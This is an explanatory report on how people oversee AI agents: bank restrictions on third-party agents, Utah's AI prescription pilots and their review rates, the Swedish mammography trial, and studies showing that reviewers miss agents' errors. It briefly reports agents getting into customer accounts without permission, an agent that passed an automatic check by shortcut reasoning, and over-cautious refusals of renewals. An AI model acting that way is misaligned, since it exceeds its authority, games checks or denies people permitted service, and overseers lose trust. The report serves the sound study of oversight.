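Banks' use of agents is harder to measure than agents' performance on tests. In *An agentic bank?*, an article in the trade publication Risk.net, Alexander and Xiao (2026) warn that claims of adoption deserve "a pinch of salt" because the industry has no clear definition of an agentic bank and no agreed way to measure the return. A bank can use the word "agentic" for both a chatbot that drafts emails and a program that moves money.

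The most concrete decisions by named banks have been to restrict agents. Daly (2026), in *Why Major Banks Are Reining in Agentic AI*, reports that JPMorgan Chase, Bank of America, Citigroup, Wells Fargo and Morgan Stanley have limited or blocked third-party agents, such as assistants that log in to accounts for customers. These decisions followed reports of agents getting into customers' accounts without permission. The banks say they have trouble telling whether the customer authorised an action or the agent exceeded its instructions.

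The restrictions apply to other people's agents, so they do not show how much freedom the five banks give their own. A bank knows which agents it has built, what each may do and where the logs are, but it knows none of this about a customer's agent. Andrew Shikiar, head of the FIDO Alliance, which sets authentication standards, supports the restrictions until agents can carry digital proof of who authorised them and for what. A bank could then check each request automatically instead of refusing them all.

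The broadest recent figures on banks' own agents come from a survey of 159 decision-makers in banking and insurance by the Handelsblatt Research Institute in Germany. IT Finanzmagazin's *Finanzinstitute setzen bei Agentic AI auf menschliche Kontrolle* (2026) reports that 37.7% said they use agents in advising private customers and 32.1% in business with corporate clients. Fewer said they use them in fraud prevention (19.5%) or legal compliance (16.4%).

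The experts HRI interviewed would let agents prepare checks, flag anomalies and run standard procedures, but would leave the final assessment of complex cases to qualified staff. Hendrik Freund, who heads Raiffeisenbank im Grabfeld, a small cooperative bank, says strategy, risk management and credit decisions must remain with the bank. He was talking about outside suppliers, so his statement does not rule out an agent that the bank runs itself. Nils Abels, a board member of Hamburger Volksbank, considers automation bias the biggest risk.

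These answers are managers' own accounts of what they do. They don't show how often an employee changes an agent's decision, or whether "use" means drafting text for an adviser or sending a message straight to a customer. SPS, a Swiss technology company, commissioned the study, and the finding that most favors outside suppliers is that 68% of respondents think specialist partners would help banks introduce agents faster and more safely. The sponsor's interest is less likely to have biased the figures on where agents work, but with 159 respondents, each has a margin of error of up to about eight percentage points.

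Vendors describe a similar division of labour in more detail. In Wehmeyer's example, reported by Mills, an agent reads an insurance claim and compares it with the customer's cover, fixed rules decide routine cases, and a person handles unusual ones. He suggests tracking how often reviewers override the agent. A falling override rate may mean that the agent has improved or that reviewers have stopped looking closely. The firm could find out which by including a few cases with known errors.

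Some of this autumn's news is about plans. Cheng (2026), in *Know your agent*, reports that Hong Kong's banking regulator has launched Project SAGE to explore safeguards for transactions that agents make on their own. The project is not itself a rule or a working payment system. Cao (2026), in *Before giving AI agents power, bankers should ask questions*, likewise emphasizes decisions banks have yet to make, including how far to delegate and who can intervene.

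*Agentic risk management could arrive 'sooner than we think'* (Lipsky, 2026) reports from an industry conference that the models are capable enough for risk management but banks lack the platforms and governance to run them safely. The test results only partly support this. A model that passes most well-defined banking tasks may be ready to prepare a risk report, but the accounting results suggest that better platforms alone would not make its judgment reliable.

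Chris Dimitriadis of ISACA, a professional association for IT auditors, told Daly that auditors must test each step an agent takes as well as the whole sequence, including unexpected actions. He also recommends that companies reassess their controls when they change the agent's model, instructions, tools or authority, with more effort for riskier changes.

### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

Knight Capital was one of the largest traders of American shares when it lost more than 460 million dollars on the morning of August 1, 2012. The program responsible did not use AI. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the American markets regulator, fined Knight 12 million dollars in 2013 and described what happened in its order.

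Knight's order router split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to the market. Before August 1, a technician copied new code to only seven of its eight servers, and nobody checked the work. The new code reused a switch that had once activated an old function, which was still on the eighth server. When the market opened, that server began to run the old function. The function was supposed to stop once it had filled a customer's order, but an earlier change had disconnected the part that kept count, so it kept sending orders.

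While processing 212 customer orders, the router made about four million trades in 154 stocks in about 45 minutes, or almost 1,500 a second. Nobody could have approved trades at that speed. They left Knight with about $3.5 billion of unwanted shares and $3.15 billion of shares it had sold without owning, and the loss averaged about $10 million a minute. The people watching did not know what was wrong, and while trying to fix it they removed the new code from the seven working servers, which then started to make the same mistake.

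Before the market opened, Knight's systems sent staff 97 emails that mentioned the error, but the firm had not designed them as alerts and staff did not act on them. The account that collected the unwanted shares had a $2 million limit, but no program enforced it. At that morning's average pace, the positions would have reached the limit in about a second. An automatic stop at that point would have prevented nearly all of the loss.

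The SEC already required such controls. Its market access rule, adopted in 2010 and phased in from 2011, obliges brokers to have systems that reject orders before they reach the market if they would exceed preset credit or capital limits, have an abnormal price or size, or appear to be duplicates. Brokers must control these limits themselves and review them regularly, and their chief executives must certify each year that the limits comply with the rule. Knight was the first firm the SEC punished under the rule, so a legal requirement had not been enough to make the limits work.

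The SEC also pointed to the lack of a simpler check, comparing the orders leaving the router with those entering it. This doesn't require judging whether a trade is wise, and it would apply equally to an agent that sends payments. A program can stop an agent that pays out more than the approved invoices allow. It would not have stopped the law firm's $23,500 payment, because the amount was correct and only the account was wrong.

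## How much supervision do AI systems get in health care?

Utah has allowed AI systems to renew and issue some prescriptions, with physicians reviewing every case at first and only a sample later. By the end of the first three months, the state had received no reports of serious harm, but reviewers working at this scale could go years without catching an error that occurs once in 2,000 cases. The best evidence for cutting back human checks comes from breast cancer screening in Sweden, where a radiologist still looks at every image.

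### Renewing prescriptions in Utah

Utah lets companies test AI products that its rules would otherwise block. The state's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy and the regulator for the field sign an agreement that sets aside specific rules for up to 12 months, with possible extensions. The first agreement in health care, signed in October 2025, lets Doctronic renew prescriptions for 192 common drugs, including treatments for high blood pressure, diabetes and depression. The agreement's first term ran to October 2026, and the office had to make a new decision for it to continue.

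The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) describes how Doctronic's AI agent renews prescriptions. A patient proves their identity through an outside service and photographs the old label or pill bottle. The agent reads the drug and dose from the photograph and compares them with the latest prescription in Surescripts, a national prescription network. It then asks the patient whether the drug is working and about side effects, other medicines, allergies, recent illness and routine blood tests. If clinical guidelines support a renewal, the agent sends the prescription to the pharmacy. If the records conflict or the case is complicated, it must pass the request to a physician. It cannot start a drug, change a dose or renew a controlled substance.

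A program can check the first half of this workflow by matching the name, drug and dose. Deciding whether the drug still suits the patient takes judgment, and the agent relies heavily on the patient's own answers.

Under the signed agreement, a physician approves every renewal for the first 250 patients before it reaches the pharmacy. For the next 1,000 patients, a physician reviews every decision after the prescription has gone out. Physicians then review 5% to 10% of renewals each month. Fortune (2026) and Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* both report a lighter second phase, in which the company will check only 10% of cases.

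The state has since tightened the first phase. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*, each group of medications now needs 250 prescriptions of its own before it can advance. This makes mistakes easier to detect in small groups. Only five of the 192 drugs on the original list are in the class for preventing blood clots, so if patients requested every drug equally often, six or seven of the first 250 renewals would be for one of those five. If the agent mishandled one in 20 of them, physicians would have had only about a 28% chance of seeing even one mistake. In 250 renewals from that class alone, they could expect about 12 mistakes. The state also removed butalbital, which treats headaches, and flecainide, which treats irregular heartbeats, from the list.

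### What the first months showed

About three months after launch, neither Doctronic nor the public had reported a serious safety incident, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*. Outside testers who tried to make the system fail found potential weaknesses, but the office thinks the safeguards make harm to ordinary users unlikely. The office did not yet have robust evidence of benefits.

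Doctronic's own physicians reviewed the first five months of cases. Fierce Healthcare reports that the agent recommended renewal for 72% of requests, and the first physician agreed with 91% of those recommendations. In the other 9%, the first physician asked for more information and a second physician reviewed the case. At least one of the two supported 97% of the recommended renewals. Of every 100 requests, the agent declined to renew 28, and physicians considered about nine of those refusals too cautious.

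The 97% agreement rate is inflated because second physicians reviewed only disputed cases, so their opinions could raise the rate but never lower it. If they had also reviewed the undisputed renewals, they would probably have questioned some of them.

Doctronic also says that its system matches clinicians' decisions 99.2% of the time. That figure appears to come from a study of 500 urgent-care telehealth visits, which both of the company's founders co-wrote. It measures agreement on treatment plans, while the leading diagnosis in that study matched only 81% of the time. The 91% from the pilot is a better guide to renewals.

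The State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a set of slides for the state medical board, reports that physicians agree with the agent about as often as they agree with each other. This is reassuring about typical cases, but rare mistakes are hard to find by counting disagreements. If physicians question 9% of renewals and the agent makes a serious error in one in 200, there will be about 18 questioned renewals for every serious error, so someone has to read each disagreement and judge its risk. Doctronic has done this, and rated the risk as minor-to-moderate or lower in every case it reported. The state has since started an independent evaluation.

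Adam Oskowitz, one of the founders, told Fierce Healthcare that the company can "tune the system" to approve more renewals. The early results would then be a weaker guide, because the agent would be approving cases it used to send to a physician.

### New prescriptions for acne

*Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Bruce, 2026) reports that Nolla Health began using AI to issue new prescriptions in Utah in October 2026. The AI uses photographs of the patient's face and clinical information to select from pre-approved treatments. It can prescribe only low-risk creams and gels, such as tretinoin, clindamycin and azelaic acid. It must turn away or refer anyone who is under 18, pregnant or breastfeeding, or who has severe acne or a condition that makes the drugs unsafe.

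Accounts of the later stages differ. ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) describes daily reviews followed by a weekly sample, while the state's FAQ describes weekly reviews followed by a monthly audit. Press reports also differ on whether the second stage ends at the pilot's 500th patient or after 500 patients of its own.

| Pilot | Approval before the prescription goes out | Review of every case afterwards | Later sample |
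|---|---|---|---|
| Doctronic, as signed | First 250 patients | Next 1,000 patients | 5–10% a month |
| Nolla, in press reports | First 100 patients | Daily, up to the 500th patient | Weekly |
| Nolla, in the state's FAQ | Every case, by two physicians | Weekly | At least 10% a month |

The state's version also sets conditions for leaving the first stage. Physicians must agree with at least 95% of the AI's decisions, and the AI must go through hundreds of cases without missing any "hard stops", rules that block a prescription. Nolla says clinicians have agreed with more than 96% of its recommendations in real cases, just above the threshold. Legion Health, whose AI renews psychiatric drugs in another Utah pilot, must reach 98% agreement and later 99%, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Utah's First-in-the-Nation Regulatory Innovation*.

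A lower threshold is reasonable if most disagreements are about which of two suitable creams to use. But an agreement rate gives a dangerous prescription the same weight as one of these minor disagreements, so the hard-stop condition probably protects patients more. That condition still depends on what patients disclose, so it will miss a pregnancy the patient does not know about.

If a severe adverse event occurs, Nolla must tell the state within 24 hours, and physicians must go back to approving every prescription. Patients can ask for a free consultation with a physician at any time.

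### Liability

Both agreements suspend some state enforcement but leave patients free to sue. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) bars Nolla from limiting its liability for physical, medical or legal harm in its user terms. According to the FAQ, companies must carry malpractice insurance that covers the AI, or insure themselves, and every prescription is issued under a human physician's licence.

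The FAQ says that the licensing standards for the physicians involved are "untouched", but the Doctronic agreement makes their position less clear. In it, the state promises not to discipline a physician merely for being the named prescriber on a renewal the AI handled, provided the physician had no direct contact with the patient. A patient could therefore have a named physician who never saw the case and whose licence is not at risk for being named.

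### Physicians' objections

Eleven of the 14 members of the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) signed a letter in April 2026 calling for the immediate suspension of Doctronic's pilot. They said the board had learned of the agreement only after the service went live. They also disputed that prescription renewals are routine, saying each one is a chance to adjust the dose, look for side effects and check that the drug still works. Without that reassessment, patients may stay on outdated treatment for months or years.

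The state refused a day later. In the Utah Division of Professional Licensing's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026), officials pointed out that a physician was still approving every renewal, that several medical professionals had reviewed the plan before launch, and that patients must see a physician regularly. The reply deals with the immediate danger but is less convincing about the later phases, when no physician will look at most renewals and the regular visits will be the main protection against outdated treatment. The state has since set up a working group with the board, which now gives feedback on new proposals.

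John Whyte of the American Medical Association also objected when the pilot began, Fortune reports. *Utah’s Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026), an analysis in JAMA Health Forum, calls the safeguards meaningful. But it criticises the limited evidence before launch and the unresolved question of accountability, according to TechRepublic's *Utah Lets an AI Chatbot Renew Some Psychiatric Prescriptions in New Pilot* (2026).

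Sara Gerke, a law professor at the University of Illinois, told ASCO AI in Oncology that a state can waive only its own rules, so Nolla's system may still need approval from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) if it counts as a medical device. Utah's FAQ says the pilots do not interfere with the FDA's authority, but that does not settle whether Nolla needed the approval.

### How medical errors differ from financial ones

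An agent could renew rivaroxaban, a blood thinner on Doctronic's list, at the old dose for a patient whose kidneys have begun to fail. The drug can then build up in the body and cause serious bleeding. Nobody can undo a bleed in the brain, whereas the law firm that put $23,500 in the wrong account could have corrected its mistake with one entry.

The patient also has little way to notice the mistake, whereas a supplier knows how much a customer owes and complains if the money doesn't arrive. The new pill bottle carries the same drug name and dose as the last one, and the patient may feel well for months. If bleeding does occur, the hospital may treat it as a known risk of the drug and never check the renewal.

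Some harm is visible only in large groups. If an agent keeps thousands of people on a blood pressure drug that no longer works well for them, a few more will have strokes, but no individual stroke can be traced to the agent. A one-year pilot is probably too short and too small to detect the increase. Wrong refusals are easier to find than in lending, because the requests an agent refuses go to a physician.

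### How likely are the reviews to reveal an error?

If an error occurs in a share $r$ of cases and physicians review $n$ of them, the chance that at least one error is among the reviewed cases is

$$1-(1-r)^n$$

This assumes that errors are independent and equally likely in every case.

| Cases reviewed | Pilot and stage | Error in 1 of 200 cases | Error in 1 of 2,000 cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | Nolla, approval stage | 39% | 5% |
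| 250 | Doctronic, approval stage as signed | 71% | 12% |
| 500 | Nolla, first two stages | 92% | 22% |
| 1,250 | Doctronic, first two stages as signed | 99.8% | 46% |

Nolla's first two stages would therefore probably include an error that affects one patient in 200, but probably not an error that affects one in 2,000. Even if physicians found nothing wrong in 500 cases, the true error rate could plausibly be as high as one in 167.

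Sampling takes much longer to turn up errors. Suppose a company issues 1,000 prescriptions a month and physicians review 10% of them. For a 95% chance that the sample includes an error that occurs once in 200 prescriptions, they would need about 600 reviews, which would take six months. For an error that occurs once in 2,000, they would need about 6,000 reviews, which would take five years. In both cases, about 30 patients would have received a wrong prescription by then. If physicians reviewed only 5%, about 60 patients would have.

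These figures also assume that physicians recognise every error, which is optimistic given automation bias. If they recognised only half the errors, the 92% chance for 500 cases would fall to 71%, and the 22% chance would fall to 12%.

Choosing which cases to review can help more than reviewing more of them. Suppose 1% of patients take a particular pair of drugs, and an error affects one in 20 of them, or one in 2,000 patients overall. A random sample of 100 patients would include about one who takes both drugs. If a program instead selected only patients taking both, reviewing 60 of them would give a 95% chance of finding the error. However, it is difficult to know in advance which pair to look for.

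### Tests in simulated patient records

Researchers can also test clinical agents without putting patients at risk. Jiang, Black and colleagues (2025) at Stanford University built MedAgentBench, a simulated medical record system with 100 patient profiles and 300 tasks written by physicians. The best model, a 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, completed 70% of the tasks. It completed 85% of those that only required looking up information, but 54% of those that required changing the record, such as by ordering a test or a drug.

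Current models are much stronger, so these scores are a poor guide to what an agent can do today. The gap between reading and acting still matters when testing newer agents, because a hospital that looked only at the overall score would overestimate how well the agent places orders, the actions most likely to harm a patient. The hospital could let the agent search records freely but require a clinician to approve its orders.

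Some failures were answers in the wrong form, such as a full sentence where the task required a number. A program can catch those before they reach the record. A correctly written order for a test the patient doesn't need would be harder to catch.

### Sweden's mammography trial

The Utah pilots compare an AI's decisions with physicians' opinions, so they cannot reveal a mistake that both make. The MASAI trial in Sweden measured what happened to patients, and it is a rare large experiment in which researchers randomly assigned patients to more or less human checking. The trial tested an image classifier that only scores mammograms, so it is not direct evidence about agents.

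Between 2021 and 2022, the trial assigned about 106,000 women to one of two groups. In the control group, two radiologists read each woman's images, as is standard in Sweden. In the other, the AI rated the risk of cancer from 1 to 10 and marked suspicious areas. One radiologist read the images with scores of 1 to 9, and two read those with a score of 10.

Hernström and colleagues (2025), in *The Lancet Digital Health*, reported that radiologists found 338 cancers in the AI group and 262 in the control group, and that the AI group required 44% fewer readings. False alarms were slightly more common in the AI group (1.5% of women against 1.4%). Some of the additional cancers may never have caused harm, because the increase was proportionally larger for cancers that had not yet spread into surrounding tissue (68 against 45) than for invasive ones (270 against 217).

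Finding more cancers does not prove that radiologists missed fewer dangerous ones. The researchers therefore waited two years and counted interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a clear screening result and before the next screening. Gommers and colleagues (2026), in *The Lancet*, reported 82 in the AI group and 93 in the control group. The difference could easily be due to chance, because the true rate in the AI group could be anywhere from 35% lower to 18% higher than in the control group. The trial was designed to rule out an increase of 20% or more, and it narrowly did.

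This is much stronger evidence than an agreement rate, because it includes cancers that neither the AI nor the radiologists noticed at the time. A similar trial of prescription renewals could randomly assign patients to the agent or to ordinary care, then compare hospital admissions a year or two later. The trial would need many more patients than the first phases of the Utah pilots, because serious harm from a routine renewal is rare.

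MASAI also removed much less human checking than Utah plans to. At least one person still read every woman's images, and two read the highest-risk ones. In Doctronic's final phase, physicians will not look at 90% to 95% of the renewals.

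## Do people catch agents' errors when they review the work?

People miss many of an agent's errors, often while feeling sure they have checked properly. In one experiment, people reviewing an agent's code fixed only 39% of its hidden defects. In another, checkpoints in a research workflow reduced the number of flawed results, and in a third, a searchable record of the agent's work helped. Most of these studies are small, and *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) points out that research on oversight relies heavily on artificial checking tasks and proxy measures.

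### Social science with and without checkpoints

*(Human) Attention Is (Still) All You Need* (Zhu, Wang and Zhang, 2026) tested HLER, a system that does economic and social research. Its language-model agents propose questions, criticise the research design and write the paper, while fixed scripts prepare the data and run the statistics. The system stops three times for a person to approve the research question, then the method for separating cause from coincidence, and finally publication. The person approves the method before seeing the final estimates, which makes it harder to choose a method because of the answer it gives.

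The comparison system used the same model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, with the same instructions for the agents that both systems shared. But it had the model write the code for the data and statistics as well, and it had no human checkpoints. Each system completed 25 runs on each of four datasets, which ranged from UK Biobank to population registers from Qing-dynasty China. Three experts judged every run without being told which system had produced it. They found a critical failure in 72 of the comparison system's 100 runs and in 16 of HLER's 100 runs.

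HLER's research improved less than those figures suggest. Zhu and colleagues counted a run as a success when the person at the last checkpoint rejected a flawed paper, because the false claim went no further. The experts judged that 35 of the 100 HLER runs lacked a credible way to identify cause and effect, compared with 69 in the other system. At least 19 of those 35 runs must therefore have counted as successes, presumably because the person stopped them. If the person stopped exactly 19 runs, 81 papers got through, and 16 of them, or about one in five, had a critical flaw.

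Zhu and colleagues then did 80 more runs on two Chinese health surveys to separate the effect of the checkpoints from that of the fixed scripts. The table shows how many runs failed.

| | Human checkpoints | No human checkpoints |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed scripts | 4 of 20 | 7 of 20 |
| Code written by the model | 9 of 20 | 14 of 20 |

Checkpoints alone cut the failures from 14 to 9, and fixed scripts alone cut them to 7. Combining the runs with and without fixed scripts, 13 of 40 failed with checkpoints and 21 of 40 without them, a gap that chance would produce about one time in ten. Combining the runs with and without checkpoints, 11 of 40 failed with fixed scripts and 23 of 40 without them, a gap that chance would produce only about one time in eighty. Despite the paper's title, the evidence for fixed scripts is stronger than the evidence for human attention. Zhu and colleagues also suggest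 that the two measures reinforce each other, but they call this exploratory, and it depends on a difference of two runs.

It is not clear how the fixed scripts helped. In the main experiment, the experts named data processing as the main problem in only one failure per system. The systems differed most in invented references or facts (21 failures against 3) and in text that did not match the results (18 against 3). The experts recorded only the most serious problem in each failed run, so some runs counted in other categories may also have had faulty code.

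One HLER run shows how a script and a person can work together. The system compared rural and urban residents to measure whether a Chinese rural health insurance scheme had reduced inflammation. This method assumes that the two groups would have changed in the same way without the scheme, but a standard statistical test showed that they were already diverging before it began. The script recorded this flaw, so the person did not have to find it unaided. The agents reviewing the draft at first understated the problem and suggested that a smaller sample might fix it. After several rounds they treated it as a reason not to publish, and the person refused approval.

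Zhu and colleagues did not measure how long people spent at the checkpoints or what they read there. A research group therefore can't use the results to work out how many hours of expert time it would take to prevent one flawed paper.

### What "14 times as many errors" means

Queen and colleagues measured how many errors reviewers find in a finished paper. They had an AI system write a paper about an early run of DiscoveryAgent, then planted 36 errors that misrepresented the code or the logs. Language models had proposed candidate errors, and the team had removed the easy ones and those that nobody could be expected to find in an hour.

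Eight reviewers, randomly divided into two groups of four, each had an hour to find errors. One group received the paper and the code and could use keyword search but no AI tools. The other group also had the complete record of the run and could ask an audit agent questions. Reviewers with the audit agent found an average of 3.5 planted errors each, compared with 0.25 for the others.

The headline figure of 14 comes from dividing 3.5 by 0.25, but the 0.25 is an average across four manual reviewers, who found one planted error in total. If they had found two, the ratio would have been 7. Even with the audit agent, a typical reviewer missed about 90% of the planted errors.

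A finding counted as valid only if it matched a planted error. GPT-5.6 Sol checked each reviewer's findings for matches five times, and the researchers settled the two doubtful cases. In the audit group, 14 of 33 findings matched, compared with one of 21 in the manual group. Some of the other 39 findings may have identified real mistakes that weren't planted, since an AI system had written the paper.

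The experiment also gave one group both a full record and an AI system to search it, so it can't show how people would do with the record alone, or with the code and an ordinary AI assistant. A scientist who normally uses AI to read unfamiliar code would probably gain less than the ratio implies.

### Why do reviewers accept work that is wrong?

Agents' mistakes often come in work that looks finished. *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) asked 36 people with at least basic Python skills to complete six programming tasks with an agent. In two of the tasks, the agent's code passed the supplied checks but contained a hidden defect. Participants knew that the checks covered only basic functions, yet they fixed just 28 of the 71 hidden defects for which the researchers had a result.

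In 34 of the 43 cases where participants left a defect in the code, they rated their confidence in the code at 4 or 5 out of 5. Asking reviewers how sure they were would therefore have helped a manager very little. Time spent was a better indicator. Participants averaged 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they did not. Some of the extra time probably went into fixing the defect, so making reviewers spend longer might not help as much as this difference suggests.

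A visible failure made people more careful, but only briefly. Participants caught 12 of 24 hidden defects in the task right after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a task with correct code came in between. The second figure comes from six people, but if it holds, an organisation that plants known errors to keep reviewers alert would have to do so often. Physicians in the later stages of Utah's prescription pilots could also become less careful, since they may see long runs of correct decisions.

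Programming skill helped more than experience with AI agents. Advanced programmers fixed 57% of the hidden defects and beginners fixed 17%, although the groups were small, with only seven advanced programmers and six beginners. People who often used AI agents did no better than those who rarely did. In earlier interviews by the same researchers, one regular user said, "Once I know it is doing a good job, then I become mindless."

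### Automation bias among doctors

Medical experiments show that wrong advice can override an expert's own judgment. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, describes a study in which Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists rate 50 mammograms alongside suggestions that the researchers had made up but presented as an AI system's. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which established trust, but 12 of the next 40 (30%) were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced readers and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones. These figures don't predict the number of errors in a hospital, because the suggestions were invented and a product in use would probably be wrong less often.

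People trained in AI can still be misled by its errors. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, researchers randomly assigned 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course on AI to receive either correct ChatGPT suggestions or suggestions with deliberate, clinically significant errors. The physicians could ignore the suggestions. NEJM Clinician reports that about 70% consulted ChatGPT and that the group given flawed advice scored significantly lower. The newsletter AI-Rx gives average scores of 84.9% with correct advice and 73.3% with flawed advice, which had errors in three of the six cases.

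The trial had no group without AI, so part of that gap may come from losing good advice rather than from following bad advice. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* comes closer to separating these effects. In its simulated study of 223 health professionals, wrong AI advice reduced their accuracy to well below their own baseline. A reviewer who sees the agent's answer first may therefore do worse than one who works out the case alone.

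There is also evidence that doctors do not always copy AI. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a randomised trial with real patients. To check whether the chatbot had influenced doctors' notes, researchers used a classifier, which could not reliably identify the notes from consultations where the chatbot had helped. This is reassuring about ordinary use, but the researchers did not plant errors, so the trial did not test whether doctors would catch them.

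### Too much output and too few records

Agents can produce work much faster than people can review it. *AI Scientist Mission Control (AIMC)* (Pal and Mueller, 2026) describes a research system called FARS that wrote more than 166 papers in about 417 hours, or about one every two and a half hours. At that rate it would write about 67 papers a week. If a careful review takes four hours, keeping up would require nearly seven full-time reviewers. An automated reviewer gave about three quarters of the first 103 papers a middling score of between 5 and 6, so its scores would not have helped people much in choosing which papers to review.

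Two agents with nearly the same accuracy can need different amounts of human review. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a test of two systems whose accuracy without human help differed by only 0.3 percentage points. To reach 76% reliability, humans had to review 39.2% of the first system's work but only 29.6% of the second's, possibly because the second gave better signals about which answers were doubtful.

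Reviewers also need a record of what the agent did, but few of the research systems that Ding and colleagues examined make one public. Queen and colleagues measured how much such records help an AI auditor. They altered 25 of the 50 claims in each report and asked GPT-5.6 Sol to find the altered ones. They scored it with F1, a measure from 0 to 1 that falls when an auditor misses altered claims or flags sound ones. The auditor scored 0.965 with DiscoveryAgent's full record and 0.268 with only the report.

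The layout of the record also affected whether auditors caught errors. In one Kosmos report, the researchers had raised a figure for data coverage from 44.3% to 58.7%. Only three of six auditors noticed, because the summary they consulted only referred them to another file for the true number. A reviewer may be unable to find the relevant action even in a log that contains every action.

### Loss of skill

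People who hand over a task may become less able to check it. *Augmentation or erosion?* discusses a 2025 Polish study by Budzyń and colleagues of 19 experienced endoscopists. The study compared 1,443 colonoscopies done without AI, before and after the clinics introduced an AI detection tool. The share in which doctors found at least one adenoma, a bowel growth that can turn into cancer, fell from 28.4% to 22.4%.

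The study did not randomly assign doctors to use AI, so a change in patients or workload could explain some of the fall. It also measured how well doctors find growths themselves, not how well they spot an AI tool's mistakes. But a doctor who misses more growths alone is also less likely to notice one that the tool has missed.

Using AI during training may have the opposite effect. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) found that doctors who trained with AI detection later did better colonoscopies than those who trained conventionally. The study included only six endoscopists, so one unusually good trainee could have produced much of the difference. The two studies do not necessarily conflict, because a beginner may learn from seeing what the tool marks, while an experienced doctor may stop searching as actively.

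### "The Oversight Fallacy"

Passi and Singh (2026), in *The Oversight Fallacy*, argue that putting a person in the loop does not by itself create oversight. Their evidence comes mainly from a computational biology laboratory, where they watched researchers test agents such as Claude Code and Codex on ordinary laboratory tasks. They say effective oversight has four components:

- knowledge of what the agent can do and how it tends to fail
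- observation of its steps and assumptions as well as its output
- control over its tools, data and permitted actions
- intervention in time to prevent or repair harm

Intervention depends on the other three, because a pause button is useless to someone who can't tell that anything is wrong. Passi and Singh say that developers nevertheless concentrate on intervention, partly because adding a confirmation prompt is easier than giving users a clear account of what the agent has done.

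Auditing an agent's finished work can catch errors that an automatic check misses. In one task, an agent had to compare how fast fruit flies moved with a light on and off. It should have calculated an average for each fly and then averaged across the group, but it used one fly to represent them all. That fly's speed happened to be close to the group's average, so the answer passed the automatic check. The researchers discovered the shortcut only when they read through the agent's steps. On another set of flies, the same shortcut could have given a badly wrong answer.

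Monitoring a running agent is harder, because the reviewer has to understand the work while it is still changing. One of the laboratory's researchers used a simple graph to check an analysis of how flies walk. The left and right legs should alternate, so if the two lines on the graph move together, something has gone wrong. But if every label had shifted by one video frame, the code would run normally and the graph would still look right. Such a shift can happen when an agent moves data between Python, which counts from zero, and MATLAB, which counts from one.

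Passi and Singh's third practice is steering, which means setting the agent's instructions and limits before it starts. The laboratory's researchers disagreed about how detailed the instructions should be. With a short prompt, the agent chose the method itself and did slightly worse in one small trial. A detailed prompt cost more to run and required the scientist to work out much of the method in advance. If scientists have to foresee every mistake, they save little time by delegating.

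Passi and Singh conclude that developers must make an agent's work easier to inspect, and that organisations must give reviewers time, training and the authority to stop the agent. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) also argues that reviewing outputs alone does not reliably catch errors, so people need to supervise agents while they run.

The fruit-fly cases show convincingly how a result can pass a check for the wrong reason, but this kind of fieldwork cannot show how often that happens. Human review also succeeded in the first case, since people found the shortcut once they looked at the right evidence. Passi and Singh's claim that human oversight will always be necessary is weaker. They argue that agents will always make some errors, but this does not establish that human review will always be the best way to catch them.

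### Can better tools make review work?

Queen and colleagues, like Zhu and colleagues, think that well-designed tools and checkpoints can make human judgment effective. Passi and Singh also want better tools, so they would partly agree, but they would differ on how much a tool can help a reviewer who has little time and is looking at a plausible answer.

A clearer display of an agent's work does not ensure that people catch its errors. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) report three studies of Magentic-UI, a web-browsing agent, with 12 people in each. In the first study, people used it to work out how much a family would save by buying annual passes to an aquarium. Ten of the 12 attempts ended with a wrong answer, even though users could read the agent's steps, edit its plan and take over the browser.

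The researchers then designed a display that listed the task's requirements and the assumptions the agent had made. People found errors faster, but their overall accuracy did not meaningfully improve, and when they missed an error they were more confident that the agent was right. The study had 12 participants, too few to reliably detect a modest gain in accuracy. Still, the increase in confidence is a reason not to judge a review tool by how much its users like it.

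Participants who accepted a wrong answer often said that the agent had followed a reasonable process. Of the three designs the researchers had tried earlier, a flowchart of the agent's steps produced the lowest rate of error-finding. Reading the steps did expose the mistake in the fruit-fly case, but the researchers had to look at which flies went into the average. A summary would have said that the agent averaged the flies' speeds, which sounds fine.

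Warnings about specific cases have worked better. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which 72 AI-trained physicians worked through six cases with optional advice from ChatGPT. The advice contained serious errors in three cases. Physicians scored significantly higher when they also saw ChatGPT's general accuracy and a traffic-light rating of each recommendation, which averaged scores from three models of different families. However, half of the advice in this experiment was wrong, so warnings were often useful. If only one recommendation in a hundred were wrong, most warnings might be false alarms, and physicians could learn to ignore them.

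The more successful tools gave reviewers new evidence about the work, while the Magentic-UI display mostly reorganised the agent's own account. HLER's script tested an assumption, the audit agent compared claims with the record, and the traffic light added a second opinion. This comparison covers only four small or narrow studies, but it is a reason for organisations to fund independent tests before better summaries.

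### When can an AI system review an agent?

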